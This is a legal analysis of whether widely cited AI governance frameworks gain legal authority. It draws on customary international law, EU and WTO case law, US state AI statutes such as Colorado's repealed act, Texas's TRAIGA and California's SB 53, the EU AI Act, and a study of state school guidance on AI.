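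A government that endorses the OECD Principles knows that they are not binding, so its endorsement by itself suggests that it feels free to depart from them. The 900 national policies that align with the Principles are therefore not evidence of customary international law unless the officials who wrote them thought they had a legal duty to follow the Principles.

Repetition may even be evidence against a general rule. The Commission warns that the same provision appearing in many treaties can mean that states accept a general rule, but it "could equally show the contrary". States sometimes repeat a provision across treaties because no general rule exists and they want the effect of one. The same reasoning should apply to governments that keep reissuing AI principles.

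### The Nuclear Weapons opinion

The best-known test of whether repeated endorsement creates law involved a UN declaration on nuclear weapons, which was worded far more strongly than any AI framework. In 1961 the General Assembly declared that using nuclear weapons would violate the UN Charter, and it then adopted resolutions recalling that declaration year after year, usually by large majorities. When the Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether the threat or use of these weapons was ever lawful, several states argued that the resolutions proved that customary law prohibited their use.

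In its 1996 advisory opinion, the Court accepted part of the argument. It held that General Assembly resolutions, though not binding, may have "normative value" and can be important evidence of a rule or of emerging *opinio juris*. To decide whether a particular resolution is such evidence, a court must look at its content and the conditions of its adoption. The Court also accepted that a series of resolutions may show *opinio juris* developing gradually, so repetition can matter.

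It did not matter enough in that case, for three reasons. Many states had voted against the resolutions or abstained. The nuclear powers and their allies had kept up a policy of deterrence, which depends on being willing to use the weapons. And each year the Assembly had asked states to negotiate a convention banning the use of nuclear weapons. The Court read this as a desire for a new prohibition, which states would have had less reason to seek if one had already existed.

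The International Law Commission's 2018 conclusions take the same approach. A resolution cannot create a customary rule by itself, but it can be evidence of a rule or contribute to its development. It can also reflect a customary rule if its content matches a general practice that states accept as law.

### Whether AI principles could qualify

The General Assembly adopted its first resolution devoted to AI in March 2024 without a vote, and more than 120 countries co-sponsored it. It therefore avoids one of the problems in the nuclear case, where states had voted against the resolutions. But it mostly encourages states to promote safe and trustworthy AI and does not declare any conduct unlawful. Because it claims less than the 1961 resolution on nuclear weapons, it is weaker evidence of a legal rule.

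Vague wording is a further obstacle. In the *North Sea Continental Shelf* cases of 1969, the International Court of Justice required that a treaty provision be capable of forming the basis of a general rule of law before it could become custom. Under the OECD's transparency principle, those who develop or operate AI should provide "meaningful information, appropriate to the context". Almost any disclosure policy would satisfy that, so it would be hard to identify a state that had broken the rule. The word "principle" does not help either. The Institut de Droit International (1987), an association of international lawyers, noted that resolutions use it for both legal and non-legal principles, and that language and context help to show which is meant.

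UNESCO's Recommendation contains a better candidate. In 2021, UNESCO's 193 member states agreed that AI systems should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance. This provision is fairly precise, concerns what governments themselves do, and had nearly universal support, although the United States was not then a member. The difficulty is state practice, because several of the governments that adopted the text run large surveillance systems that use AI and defend them as lawful. The nuclear case was similar, in that how states armed themselves did not match how they voted.

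Some provisions in AI frameworks restate binding law. A state that has ratified a human rights treaty may not discriminate by race, whether an official or an algorithm makes the decision. A framework that repeats this duty may help explain how it applies to software, but the duty comes from the treaty and does not depend on whether anyone cites the framework.

A court today is very unlikely to find that any of the general AI principles is customary international law, and further endorsements would do little to change this. More useful evidence would be a government protesting that another state's AI system violated international law, or a legislature explaining that it was passing an AI statute because custom required it. The Commission regards express public statements of this kind as the clearest evidence that a state accepts a rule as law. If such a rule did form, it would not bind a state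 that had clearly and persistently objected while it was forming.

### A non-binding text that courts do follow

The strongest evidence that citation can build authority in international law comes from the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility, which set out when a state has broken its obligations and what it then owes. The articles never became a treaty, yet Bordin (2014) reports that 210 decisions had cited the material. He finds the relationship between its form and its authority paradoxical. He uses the legal historian Nils Jansen's term for such texts, "non-legislative codifications", meaning texts that the legal profession accepts as authoritative although no legislature enacted them.

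Some of this authority probably comes from use, as with the Massachusetts evidence handbook. But the tribunals had to apply the law of state responsibility in any case, and they needed a text because no general treaty on the subject existed. The articles are presented as a description of that law.

The International Law Commission has been trying to explain how much weight non-binding texts deserve. Judges may use court decisions and scholarship as "subsidiary means" of identifying the rules of international law, and the Commission would add the work of expert bodies and the resolutions of international organisations. It adopted its draft conclusions on the subject on first reading in April 2026. The criteria for weight in its *Subsidiary means for the determination of rules of international law* (2025) include representativeness, quality of reasoning, expertise, the level of agreement among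 those involved, the body's mandate, and "the reception by States and other entities".

Reception is the closest international law comes to a rule that citations count. The Commission also applies this criterion to its own output, whose weight it says depends "above all" on how states receive it. The criterion is weak, however, if the tribunals that cited an article were just following one another. The Commission's list of criteria is open-ended, so a judge could ask whether each tribunal had examined state practice for itself, but the list does not require this.

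Members also disagreed about including resolutions. Oyarzábal (2025), in *Subsidiary Means for the Determination of Rules of International Law*, records that some thought resolutions were part of making law and had little place among the means of identifying it. Others answered that relying only on judgments and scholarship favours Western views, whereas resolutions represent more regions. The Commission included resolutions but said only that they "may be used" as subsidiary means.

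Most AI frameworks would gain little authority from these rules, even those that states received well. Subsidiary means are not a source of law. They help a judge find and understand rules that already exist, and the OECD and NIST were giving advice about AI, not trying to describe what international law already requires. The Commission would also look at how many of an expert body's members are competent in international law, and the engineers who write AI standards generally aren't.

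### The duty to consider in EU law

EU law gives some non-binding texts a more definite status. Under the EU treaties, recommendations have no binding force, and in 1989 the Court of Justice of the European Union had to decide whether national judges could therefore ignore them. Salvatore Grimaldi, an Italian who had worked in Belgium, wanted the Belgian authorities to recognise a hand condition as an occupational disease, although it was not on the national list. He relied on two European Commission recommendations from the 1960s that encouraged member states to compensate workers for a wider range of diseases.

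The Court held in *Grimaldi* that the recommendations gave the claimant no enforceable rights. But national courts "are bound to take recommendations into consideration" when deciding cases, especially where a recommendation supplements a binding EU provision or helps to interpret national law that implements the recommendation. A Belgian judge could still rule against Grimaldi, but only after considering the recommendations.

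This is a weak form of legal authority that comes from the recommendation's place in the EU legal system. It applies even to a recommendation that nobody has ever cited, but not to the OECD Principles, although governments around the world have endorsed them.

The Court extended this approach to agency guidelines in *FBF* (2021). The European Banking Authority, an EU agency, had issued guidelines on how banks should design and monitor products for retail customers. The regulation that created the agency requires banks and national supervisors to "make every effort to comply". Each supervisor must also announce whether it will comply and give reasons if it won't. The French supervisor announced that it would, and the French banking federation challenged that decision in court.

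The Court of Justice held that the guidelines were not binding, so nobody could ask the EU's courts to annul them directly. National courts should still take them into consideration, and could ask the Court of Justice whether they were valid. The Court upheld the guidelines because the agency had acted within its powers. If the agency had exceeded its powers, the guidelines would have been invalid even if every supervisor in Europe had promised to follow them.

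Under such a system, adoption adds to the pressure to comply without changing the legal duty to explain. A supervisor that departs from the guidelines has to explain itself in public, which is more awkward when all the others have complied.

Standards can go further and become part of EU law. In *James Elliott* (2016), a builder bought crushed rock from Irish Asphalt for a youth centre in Dublin, and pyrite in the rock swelled and damaged the building. The contract referred to an Irish version of a European standard for such material. A private standards body had written the standard, and compliance was voluntary.

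The Court of Justice held that this standard formed part of EU law and that the Court had jurisdiction to interpret it. The European Commission had requested the standard under a directive and published a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. Products that met the standard were then presumed fit for use, which let them circulate freely in the EU market. But the Court also held that this presumption did not decide the dispute between buyer and seller. Irish contract law still governed whether the rock was of merchantable quality.

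Both parts of the ruling are relevant to AI. The EU AI Act gives legal effects to harmonised standards that go through this official procedure. ISO/IEC 42001 does not gain those effects merely because companies in many countries are certified under it. Even a standard that goes through the procedure may not settle whether a developer was negligent or broke a contract.

OECD texts can also enter EU law when legislators borrow from them. In tax cases decided in 2019, including *N Luxembourg 1*, the Court of Justice interpreted the term "beneficial owner" in a directive. Because the EU's legislators had drawn on the OECD's non-binding model tax convention, the Court treated that model as relevant, along with the OECD's commentaries and later amendments to them. The AI Act's definition of an AI system similarly follows the OECD's, so a court might well consult the OECD's explanation of it. The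 court could do so because the EU's legislature borrowed the text, and it would add little if many other governments quoted the same definition.

### How a sardine standard acquired force

Trade law has produced the biggest change in the status of a voluntary text. The Codex Alimentarius Commission, which two UN agencies set up in the 1960s, publishes food standards that governments may use or ignore. Its standard on canned sardines reserves the plain name "sardines" for *Sardina pilchardus*, a fish caught mainly in European and North African waters. Sellers may call about twenty other species sardines if they add a qualifier such as a country or region ("Pacific sardines").

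A 1989 European regulation was stricter and allowed only *Sardina pilchardus* to be sold as preserved sardines. This excluded *Sardinops sagax*, a related species that Peru catches. In 2001 Peru complained to the World Trade Organization, relying on Article 2.4 of the WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade. That article requires governments to use relevant international standards, including those about to be completed, "as a basis for" their technical regulations, unless the standards would be an ineffective or inappropriate way of achieving a legitimate objective.

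The WTO's Appellate Body ruled for Peru in *EC–Sardines* (2002). It reasoned in these steps:

- The European measure was a technical regulation, because it laid down mandatory characteristics for an identifiable product. It made no difference that it was older than the WTO agreement.
- The Codex standard was a relevant international standard. The European side argued that only standards adopted by consensus qualified, and the Appellate Body disagreed.
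- The regulation did not use the standard as a basis. That would require a very close relationship between the two, and here they contradicted each other, since Codex allowed Peru's fish to be sold under a qualified name and the regulation did not.
- Peru had to prove that the standard was effective and appropriate for Europe's objectives, which were consumer protection, market transparency and fair competition. It succeeded, because a label such as "Pacific sardines" tells consumers what they are buying, and the evidence did not show that most European consumers thought only one species could be a sardine.

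The EU changed its rules in 2003 so that Peruvian producers could use the word "sardines" along with the scientific name of the species. The Codex standard that led to this change was not binding in itself. The obligation came from Article 2.4, and the number of countries that followed or cited the standard played no part in the reasoning.

In an earlier dispute, the United States and Canada challenged the EU's ban on hormone-treated beef under a related WTO agreement. The panels treated Codex's standards for growth hormones in beef as international standards, although Codex had adopted them in 1995 by 33 votes to 29, with seven abstentions. They held that it did not matter whether a standard had passed by consensus or by a narrow majority. A text that almost half of the voting governments had opposed could therefore have legal consequences that the OECD Principles, with no recorded opposition,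 do not have.

### Whether AI standards could do the same

To repeat Peru's success, an exporter's government would need, among other things, an AI standard from an international standardising body. In *US–Tuna II* (2012), a dispute about "dolphin-safe" labels, the Appellate Body required such a body to have recognised activities in standardisation and to be open to the relevant bodies of all WTO members. It rejected the standard in that case because countries could join the organisation behind it only by invitation. ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission would probably pass this test. The OECD would probably fail because it also admits members by invitation, and so would NIST, because it is a national agency.

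The number of countries involved matters a little. The Appellate Body thought that a standards body's activities were more likely to be "recognised" if many countries took part in developing its standards. But a government that only cites a finished standard has not taken part in developing it.

The agreement also covers only goods. A law on AI in cars, toys or medical devices could fall under it, but a chatbot used through a website looks more like a service. Under a milder provision in the WTO's agreement on services, a panel judging certain licensing and technical requirements takes account of international standards that the regulating country itself applies.

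An exporter relying on ISO/IEC 42001 would have the most difficulty showing that the standard was relevant. The sardine standard and the European regulation both covered how to label canned sardines. ISO/IEC 42001 covers how an organisation manages its AI, and an organisation with excellent procedures can still make an unsafe product. A government that required accuracy tests for diagnostic software could argue that the standard was irrelevant to the tests, or that management procedures alone would not protect patients effectively. It could also adopt the standard and add its own tests, which would not obviously contradict it. The exporter would have a much stronger case with a technical standard that specified how to measure the accuracy of diagnostic software.

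Enforcement has also become harder. The WTO's Appellate Body lost its quorum in December 2019. Since then, a government that loses before a panel has been able to block the ruling by appealing to a body that cannot hear the case. Some WTO members have agreed on a substitute appeal process among themselves, but the United States has not joined.

Governments have a reason to use ISO's AI standards even if nobody sues. Under Article 2.5 of the WTO Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, a technical regulation that pursues a legitimate objective and accords with a relevant international standard is presumed not to be an unnecessary obstacle to trade. A regulator choosing between ISO's text and an equally good one from NIST would have a legal reason to prefer ISO's, even if ten times as many companies were using NIST's. This incentive applies only to governments, so a developer may still ignore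 the standard until a government writes it into law.

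## Statutes that name voluntary AI frameworks

Legislatures in five American states have written voluntary AI frameworks into binding law. *Incentives or Obligations?*, Fryc's survey for the Future of Privacy Forum, concludes that the AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001 are turning into "de facto legal requirements". Most of the statutes fall short of that, because they only require a firm to consider a framework or describe how it uses one. Colorado repealed its statute, the most demanding of them, before it took effect.

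| Law | Frameworks it names | Effect | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado SB 24-205 (2024) | AI RMF, ISO/IEC 42001, or an equivalent | Duty to consider, and an affirmative defence | Repealed before it took effect |
| Montana SB 212 (2025) | AI RMF, an ISO standard, or another recognised framework | Duty to consider | In force |
| Texas HB 149 (2025) | NIST's generative AI profile, or another recognised framework | Defence in one situation | In force |
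| California SB 53 (2025) | None by name | Duty to disclose | In force |
| New York RAISE Act (as amended in 2026) | None by name | Duty to disclose | Starts 1 January 2027 |
| Colorado SB 26-189 (2026) | None | None | Due to start 1 January 2027 |

### Duties to consider a framework

Montana places a mild duty on operators of critical infrastructure that an AI system controls in whole or in part. Under the Montana Code Annotated's *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (2025), the operator must write a risk management policy that is reasonable and "considers" the latest AI RMF, an ISO standard or another recognised framework. An operator could study the AI RMF, reject most of its advice and still comply, as long as its own policy was reasonable. The Belgian judge in *Grimaldi* had much the same freedom. The operator can also write the policy after switching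 the system on, and a plan it prepared under federal requirements is enough.

According to MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom*, the bill originally contained a stricter rule requiring operators to be able to disable the AI system's control and hand the infrastructure back to people. Legislators removed that rule and kept the risk policy.

Montana's code also cites the ISO standard for AI by the wrong number, "ISO/IEC 4200" instead of ISO/IEC 42001. ISO 4200 covers the dimensions of steel tubes. A court would almost certainly read the provision as the legislature meant it, but the mistake suggests that nobody who worked on the bill looked closely at the standard.

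The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) covered "high-risk" AI systems, meaning those that make, or are a substantial factor in making, decisions about matters such as jobs, loans, housing and health care. A company that used such a system had to run a programme for managing the risk of discrimination. The programme had to be "reasonable considering" the guidance in the AI RMF, ISO/IEC 42001 or an equivalent framework, along with the company's size, the nature of its systems and the sensitivity of its data. Because the framework was only one of several things to weigh, the wording is looser than Fryc's description of it as a requirement to align with a framework.

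A New York bill, S 1169, is the clearest example of a duty to follow a framework. It would require developers and users of AI systems to have a risk management policy that conforms to the AI RMF or to another standard the state's attorney general designates. Fryc's survey, written while Colorado's repeal was still a proposal, lists the New York bill as pending.

### Defences and presumptions

Lawyers often describe the Texas act as protecting companies that comply with a NIST framework. Greenberg Traurig's *TRAIGA*, for example, calls it a "safe harbor" for substantial compliance. The text is narrower. Under the Texas Business and Commerce Code's *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025), a defendant is not liable if it discovers its violation in one of four ways:

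- feedback from someone who believes that a violation has occurred
- testing, including red-team testing, in which people attack a system to find its faults
- following guidelines from a state agency
- an internal review, if the defendant also substantially complies with NIST's generative AI profile or another recognised framework

Only the last of these depends on a framework. A company that doesn't use NIST's profile is equally protected if its testers find the problem. Even following the profile perfectly gives a company no protection under this provision unless it discovers the violation.

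The Texas act also presumes that every defendant used reasonable care unless the attorney general shows otherwise, and this presumption doesn't depend on a framework either. It seems out of place in an act whose main prohibitions concern intentional conduct, and it may be left over from an earlier draft. Tech Policy Press' *Texas Just Created a New Model for State AI Regulation* reports that the first version, introduced in December 2024, would have regulated high-risk systems extensively, and that the legislature later cut it back.

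Some of the 2026 bills would give more legal protection to firms that follow a framework. Washington's HB 2157 contains a presumption of conformity, which treats a developer or user that follows the AI RMF or ISO/IEC 42001 as complying with the statute. Bills in Illinois, Maryland and Vermont would protect firms from product liability claims, which injured people can bring themselves. Developers would have to test and audit their systems "consistent with industry best practices" and send the attorney general a data sheet on training data, foreseeable risks and test results. Companies that only use the systems would need a risk management framework based partly on outside standards. These bills were also pending when Fryc wrote.

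A defence against private lawsuits would be far more valuable to firms than the Texas defence, because only the attorney general can enforce the Texas act. It would also give firms a reason to prefer the least demanding framework, unless a court or agency checked the framework's quality.

### Duties to disclose

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a large frontier developer as a company with annual revenue above $500 million that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each such developer must publish a frontier safety framework that describes how it "approaches" ten subjects. The first is "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". The act doesn't name any of these standards.

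The Governor of California (2025) summarised this as a duty to describe how the company "has incorporated" such standards, which assumes it has. Under the statute's broader wording, a developer could probably comply by explaining that it had considered ISO/IEC 42001 and decided not to use it.

The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation if a large developer fails to comply with its own framework. A promise in that framework to follow the AI RMF is therefore legally enforceable against the developer, but describing its approach as "informed by" the AI RMF commits it to almost nothing. A developer may also drop a commitment if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. The act thus encourages developers to mention standards but gives them a reason to keep the mentions vague.

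Another part of SB 53 can make non-binding guidance fully binding. Developers must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services, usually within 15 days. The office may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to California's. If a developer declares that it will use the designated document, meeting the document's standards counts as complying with California's reporting rules, and failing to meet them is a violation. Guidance that creates no duty under federal law could therefore bind a developer under California law. The office must judge the document by its purpose and requirements, so the number of other states using it is irrelevant.

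Wide adoption had some influence on SB 53. In its findings, the legislature noted that the major developers had already made publishing these frameworks "an industry best practice", but that not all of them reported consistently enough to protect the public. Legislators could require the practice partly because it was already common. However, the findings refer to a practice among developers and don't mention how often anyone had cited a particular text.

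New York copied most of this. Governor Hochul signed the original RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it, and signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) notes that the amended act closely follows California's. The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026) requires the developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" the same ten subjects, including the same three kinds of standards. New York also repeats California's finding about best practice and allows its regulator to designate federal guidance on incident reporting.

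New York's enforcement may prove stronger. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can make rules under the RAISE Act (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). If the office specified which standards a developer had to discuss, New York's wording would become more definite than California's.

Several 2026 bills would turn disclosure into a duty to act. Two in Illinois, SB 3312 and HB 4799, would require frontier developers to implement a framework that incorporates or considers outside standards, and would require officials to consider the same standards when making rules under the act. Bills in Utah, Tennessee and Nebraska, and another in Illinois, would also require a separate plan for protecting children. Like California's law, they refer to standards generally and don't name NIST or ISO.

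All these state laws are vulnerable to federal action. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) warns that the California and New York acts could conflict with an executive order in which President Trump told federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard". An executive order doesn't repeal a state law, but if a court struck down one of these acts, the act's reference to outside standards would also lose legal force.

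### One firm, three lawsuits

Suppose a staffing agency with 200 employees uses an AI system to rank job applicants. It follows the AI RMF in full, including the generative AI profile, but has not adopted ISO/IEC 42001. The system turns out to lower the rankings of older applicants, and the attorney general sues. How much following the framework helps the agency depends on the state, the year and how the agency found the problem.

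| How the agency found the problem | Texas | Colorado under the 2024 act | Colorado under the 2026 act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal review | The framework completes the defence | Probably no defence without ISO/IEC 42001 | No framework defence |
| Red-team test | Defence with or without the framework | Probably no defence without ISO/IEC 42001 | No framework defence |
| Notice from the attorney general | The framework probably doesn't help, but the agency has 60 days to cure | No framework defence | The framework doesn't help, but the agency usually has 60 days to cure |

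In Texas, the attorney general would have to prove that the agency intended to discriminate, because under the act an unequal effect is not enough by itself. If a manager deliberately set the system to reject older people and an internal review uncovered this, complying with the profile would protect the agency from a civil penalty of $80,000 to $200,000 for each violation that a court found uncurable. If a red-team test uncovered it, the agency would have the same protection even if it had not complied with the profile. The agency's records under the AI RMF might also help show that it did not intend to discriminate, but the statute does not give them that effect.

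Under Colorado's 2024 act, unequal effects could count as algorithmic discrimination, and the agency would have had to use reasonable care to protect applicants from it. Its work under the AI RMF would have helped it meet the duty to run a risk programme, which was one of several conditions for a presumption that it had used reasonable care. The others included annual impact assessments, notices to applicants and a chance to appeal.

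The affirmative defence would have been harder to use. The agency had to discover the violation through user feedback, red-teaming or internal review, cure it, and otherwise comply with both the AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001. The statute also accepted "another" recognised framework if it was at least substantially equivalent to the act's own requirements. The agency would have had only a weak argument that the AI RMF qualified by itself under this alternative, because the legislature would then have had no reason to pair it with ISO/IEC 42001. The attorney general could have solved this by designating the AI RMF as sufficient alone.

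Colorado's replacement law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), instead requires the agency to tell applicants that it is using the system, explain a rejection within 30 days, and offer to correct wrong data and have a person review the decision where this is commercially reasonable. Following a framework doesn't count toward any of these requirements, so an agency could comply without using the AI RMF, and would be in violation if it followed the AI RMF but sent no explanations.

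The rejected applicants could still sue for discrimination under Colorado's older laws. In such a case, the 2026 act divides fault between the company that developed the system and the one that used it. The agency's AI RMF records might help it argue for a smaller share, but a judge would decide how much weight to give them.

### Colorado's reversal

Colorado replaced its 2024 act within two weeks. According to FastDemocracy's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), sponsors introduced the new bill on 1 May 2026, both chambers had passed it by 9 May, and the governor signed it on 14 May. The 2024 act was due to start on 30 June, so it will never take effect, as Morrison Foerster (2026) points out.

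A federal court had already temporarily blocked enforcement of the old law on 27 April, according to Scace's *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (2026). Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* reports that Colorado's attorney general had also confirmed that he would not enforce it that summer. A pending lawsuit by xAI, the AI developer, could delay the new law's start date, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

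The Colorado legislature removed the duty to run a risk programme, the affirmative defence and every mention of the AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001. Mondaq's *Colorado Governor Signs SB 189, Significantly Amending the State's AI Law* counts the risk programmes and annual impact assessments among the old law's most burdensome requirements.

The repeal is a useful test because it changed a statute but not the frameworks. NIST did not rewrite the AI RMF in those two weeks, and governments elsewhere kept citing it, but it lost all the legal effect it was about to have in Colorado. The authority a framework gains from being named in a statute depends on that statute, so the legislature can withdraw it without finding fault in the framework.

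Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) attributes the repeal to concern about overregulation, so it does not seem to have been a judgment on the AI RMF's quality. The article sees the same concern in the Trump administration's campaign against state AI laws and in the EU's agreement that month to delay parts of its AI Act. Evidently, governments can be encouraged by other governments' decisions to repeal or delay AI rules, as well as by the rules they adopt.

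Colorado's 2024 act may still have had practical effects. Companies had two years to prepare for it, and those that built programmes around the AI RMF have little reason to dismantle them, especially if their customers now expect them. The act's wording also remains in the Texas and Montana acts, which likewise accept another "nationally or internationally recognized risk management framework for artificial intelligence systems". The two later states either copied Colorado or drew on a common source, and Colorado's repeal did not change their laws.

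### What makes a framework "recognised"

Wide citation is most likely to have a legal effect through the shared phrase "nationally or internationally recognised". Suppose a company in Texas follows Singapore's model framework for AI governance instead of NIST's profile, and an internal review finds a violation. To use the defence, the company must show that Singapore's framework is nationally or internationally recognised. The Texas statute doesn't define recognition or appoint anyone to decide it. The company's lawyers would probably point to governments that cite the framework, companies that use it, and NIST's crosswalk between the AI RMF and Singapore's testing scheme. If the judge accepted this evidence, the citations would have helped the company escape liability.

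A framework probably needs some minimum level of recognition to qualify, and further citations beyond that add nothing. It must also be a risk management framework. The OECD Principles are among the most widely cited texts in the field, but a judge could reasonably decide that they don't qualify because they are a short list of values and policy recommendations.

Recognition is also a poor measure of quality. Colorado's 2024 act required an alternative framework to be at least substantially equivalent to the act's own requirements. Texas and Montana left that condition out, so a well-known but undemanding framework could qualify when a rigorous but obscure one would not. If the framework became well known through a cascade, with adopters copying one another, its wide adoption would give a judge very little evidence that it worked.

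California uses a similar test for a different purpose. Each year its Department of Technology must recommend whether to update some of SB 53's definitions, such as "frontier model", to reflect technological developments, scientific literature and "widely accepted national and international standards". The department must therefore take wide acceptance into account, but the legislature can ignore its recommendations.

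### Codes and standards under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act leaves much less room for dispute. It gives anyone who follows a harmonised standard a presumption of conformity, which a regulator can still try to rebut by proving a violation. Harmonised standards go through the same official procedure as the crushed-rock standard in *James Elliott*.

ISO/IEC 42001 does not have this status. European standards bodies have been drafting a separate quality management standard for the AI Act, largely because ISO/IEC 42001 helps an organisation manage risks to its own objectives, while the Act covers risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights.

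The code of practice for general-purpose AI has a weaker effect. Until a harmonised standard exists, developers may rely on the code to show that they meet their obligations under the Act, but the Act uses the term "presumption of conformity" only for harmonised standards. A developer that does not sign the code has the same obligations, but must show the Commission that it meets them by other adequate means.

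Signing a code can also affect penalties. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. When it sets the amount, it must take into account any commitments the company made under a code.

The code's status depends on the Commission too. In August 2025 the Commission and a board of national representatives assessed the code and found it adequate. If they had found it inadequate, the Act would have allowed the Commission to set common rules instead. A code with more signatories but no such assessment would not have given developers the same assurance.

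Voluntary standards nevertheless affected when the binding law would start. The Act's rules for high-risk systems were due to apply in August 2026, but the standards bodies had fallen behind. In November 2025 the Commission proposed linking the start of those rules to the availability of standards and other support, with a final deadline that would apply regardless. The agreement of May 2026 that Goodwin mentions set fixed dates instead: December 2027 for most high-risk uses, and August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws already cover. The delay shows how much regulators had come to rely on voluntary standards. That reliance came from the legislature's decision to design the Act around the standards, and can't have come from wide use or citation, because the standards were unfinished.

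### Fixed references and "the latest version"

A legislature that refers to a framework has to decide whether the issuer's later changes will apply. It can adopt one edition, such as version 1.0 of the AI RMF (a fixed reference), or whatever edition is current (a moving reference). Colorado's 2024 act and Montana's act refer to the "latest version" of the AI RMF, and Texas refers to the "most recent version" of the generative AI profile.

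Moving references, which point to the latest version of a document, let an outside body change the effect of a state's law. When NIST finishes revising the AI RMF, operators of critical infrastructure in Montana will have to consider the new version, even though Montana's legislature will not have voted on it. In Colorado, a company accused of algorithmic discrimination would have had a defence that depended partly on this federal framework, from which the White House wanted to remove material on diversity and equity.

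Lawyers object that this delegates lawmaking. Voters in Montana can remove their legislators but have no direct say over NIST, and even less over ISO, which is a private body. American state courts have often been suspicious of laws that adopt future versions of an outside text. To avoid the constitutional problem, some read an ambiguous reference as adopting only the version that existed when the law was passed. Texas courts scrutinize delegation to private bodies especially closely. In 1997 the state's Supreme Court struck down a scheme that let a private foundation charge cotton growers for eradicating the boll weevil. Under the court's test, judges consider, among other things, whether a public body can review the private one's decisions and whether the people affected have a voice in them.

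The objection is weaker against a statute that offers a defence than against one that imposes a duty. A Texas company that dislikes NIST's revision can use another recognised framework or rely on testing and feedback instead. Montana's operators only have to consider the new text. The objection would be much stronger against a law that punished companies for not following NIST's future revisions, but even then it might not succeed everywhere. In 1958 the US Supreme Court upheld a federal statute that applies state criminal law on federal land, including criminal laws that the states pass later.

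Fixed references, by contrast, can become outdated. Federal agencies generally have to use them, because a regulation that incorporates an outside document covers only the approved edition, and the agency must amend the regulation to adopt a newer one. A state that had fixed its law to the January 2023 AI RMF would now be relying on a text that NIST wrote before companies began using AI agents widely. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) criticises California's act for lacking "updateability", because changing its definitions requires a new statute. The group would prefer a federal law that lets agencies start formal standard-setting and require companies to follow the resulting standards.

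California's rule on federal guidance is a sensible compromise. The Office of Emergency Services must choose a document by regulation, check that its reporting standards are at least equivalent to the state's, and revoke the choice if they no longer are. The EU similarly lists particular editions of standards in the Official Journal. In both cases, a public body still decides which text has legal effect.

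A reference to an outside standard can also make the law harder to access. The AI RMF is free to download, but ISO sells ISO/IEC 42001. A small company in Colorado would have had to buy part of the text that determined whether it had a defence. The EU's Court of Justice considered a similar problem in a 2024 case about toy safety standards. It held that there was an overriding public interest in access to the disputed standards because harmonised standards form part of EU law.

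### A "voluntary framework" with export controls behind it

The US government has shown that a framework can change developers' conduct without any of these statutory effects. In June 2026 an executive order called for a "voluntary framework" under which developers would give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order expressly disclaims any licensing requirement. A developer would not break the law merely by declining to take part.

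Other events that month made refusal look risky. On 12 June the Commerce Department used its power over exports to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An October 2026 analysis in *Lawfare*, a publication on law and national security, describes the result as a licensing system in practice.

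If that description is right, the framework has considerable practical authority, but that authority did not come from citation. Developers had reason to cooperate because the government that wanted early access could also stop them from offering their models. Few people could have cited the framework's details, since *The Information* reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information about it.

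## Tracing citations and copied text in government AI documents

Laws that name AI frameworks get their force from legislatures, and wide citation contributes little to it. Citation could still have practical effects if it changes what other governments write. Researchers have begun to test this by counting references in government documents and comparing the documents' wording.

### School guidance from 35 states and Puerto Rico

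The most detailed study, *U.S. State Guidance on AI in K-12 Education* (Memon, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026), collected the latest AI guidance from the education departments of 35 states and Puerto Rico, 1,539 pages in all. The guidance is non-binding, and each department was free to write its own.

The researchers searched every document for web links and for the names of organisations, laws and frameworks. After removing links to a state's own website, file hosts and AI products, they had 5,351 references to 328 sources. That total includes repeated mentions, so a long document can add many. For most of the analysis, they counted each source once per document, which gave a median of 19 sources per document.

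Two-thirds of the sources appear in only one document. The sources that many documents share are mostly federal laws and a few national organisations. A federal law on student privacy appears in 29 of the 36 documents. TeachAI, a non-profit initiative that offers schools a toolkit with model guidance, appears in 28 (78%). Two other non-profits, Code.org and Digital Promise, appear in 16 each. Code.org helped to launch TeachAI and all three wrote its toolkit together, so they are not independent sources, and a state that cites all of them may be relying on the same few authors three times.

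Some departments copied TeachAI's text as well as citing it. Wyoming used its template word for word, and Utah and West Virginia adapted it. To look for copying more widely, the researchers compared the documents and found 6,239 shared ten-word phrases and 88 near-identical sentences. The phrase count makes the copying look more extensive than it is, because the phrases overlap and a single copied passage of 100 words contains 91 of them. The comparison also doesn't show who copied whom, and two departments that quote the same federal law will share phrases even if neither has read the other's guidance.

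Fewer documents cite another state's work than cite TeachAI or the student-privacy law. The researchers found 61 citations of other states, in 21 of the 36 documents. They classified 8 as explicit adoptions, in which the document takes something specific from the other state and acknowledges it. Wisconsin, for instance, presents some material as "borrowed from" Washington. The other 53 are references, which list the other state's work without taking anything from it. Of these, 36 are footnotes or bibliography entries and 17 are items in lists of resources.

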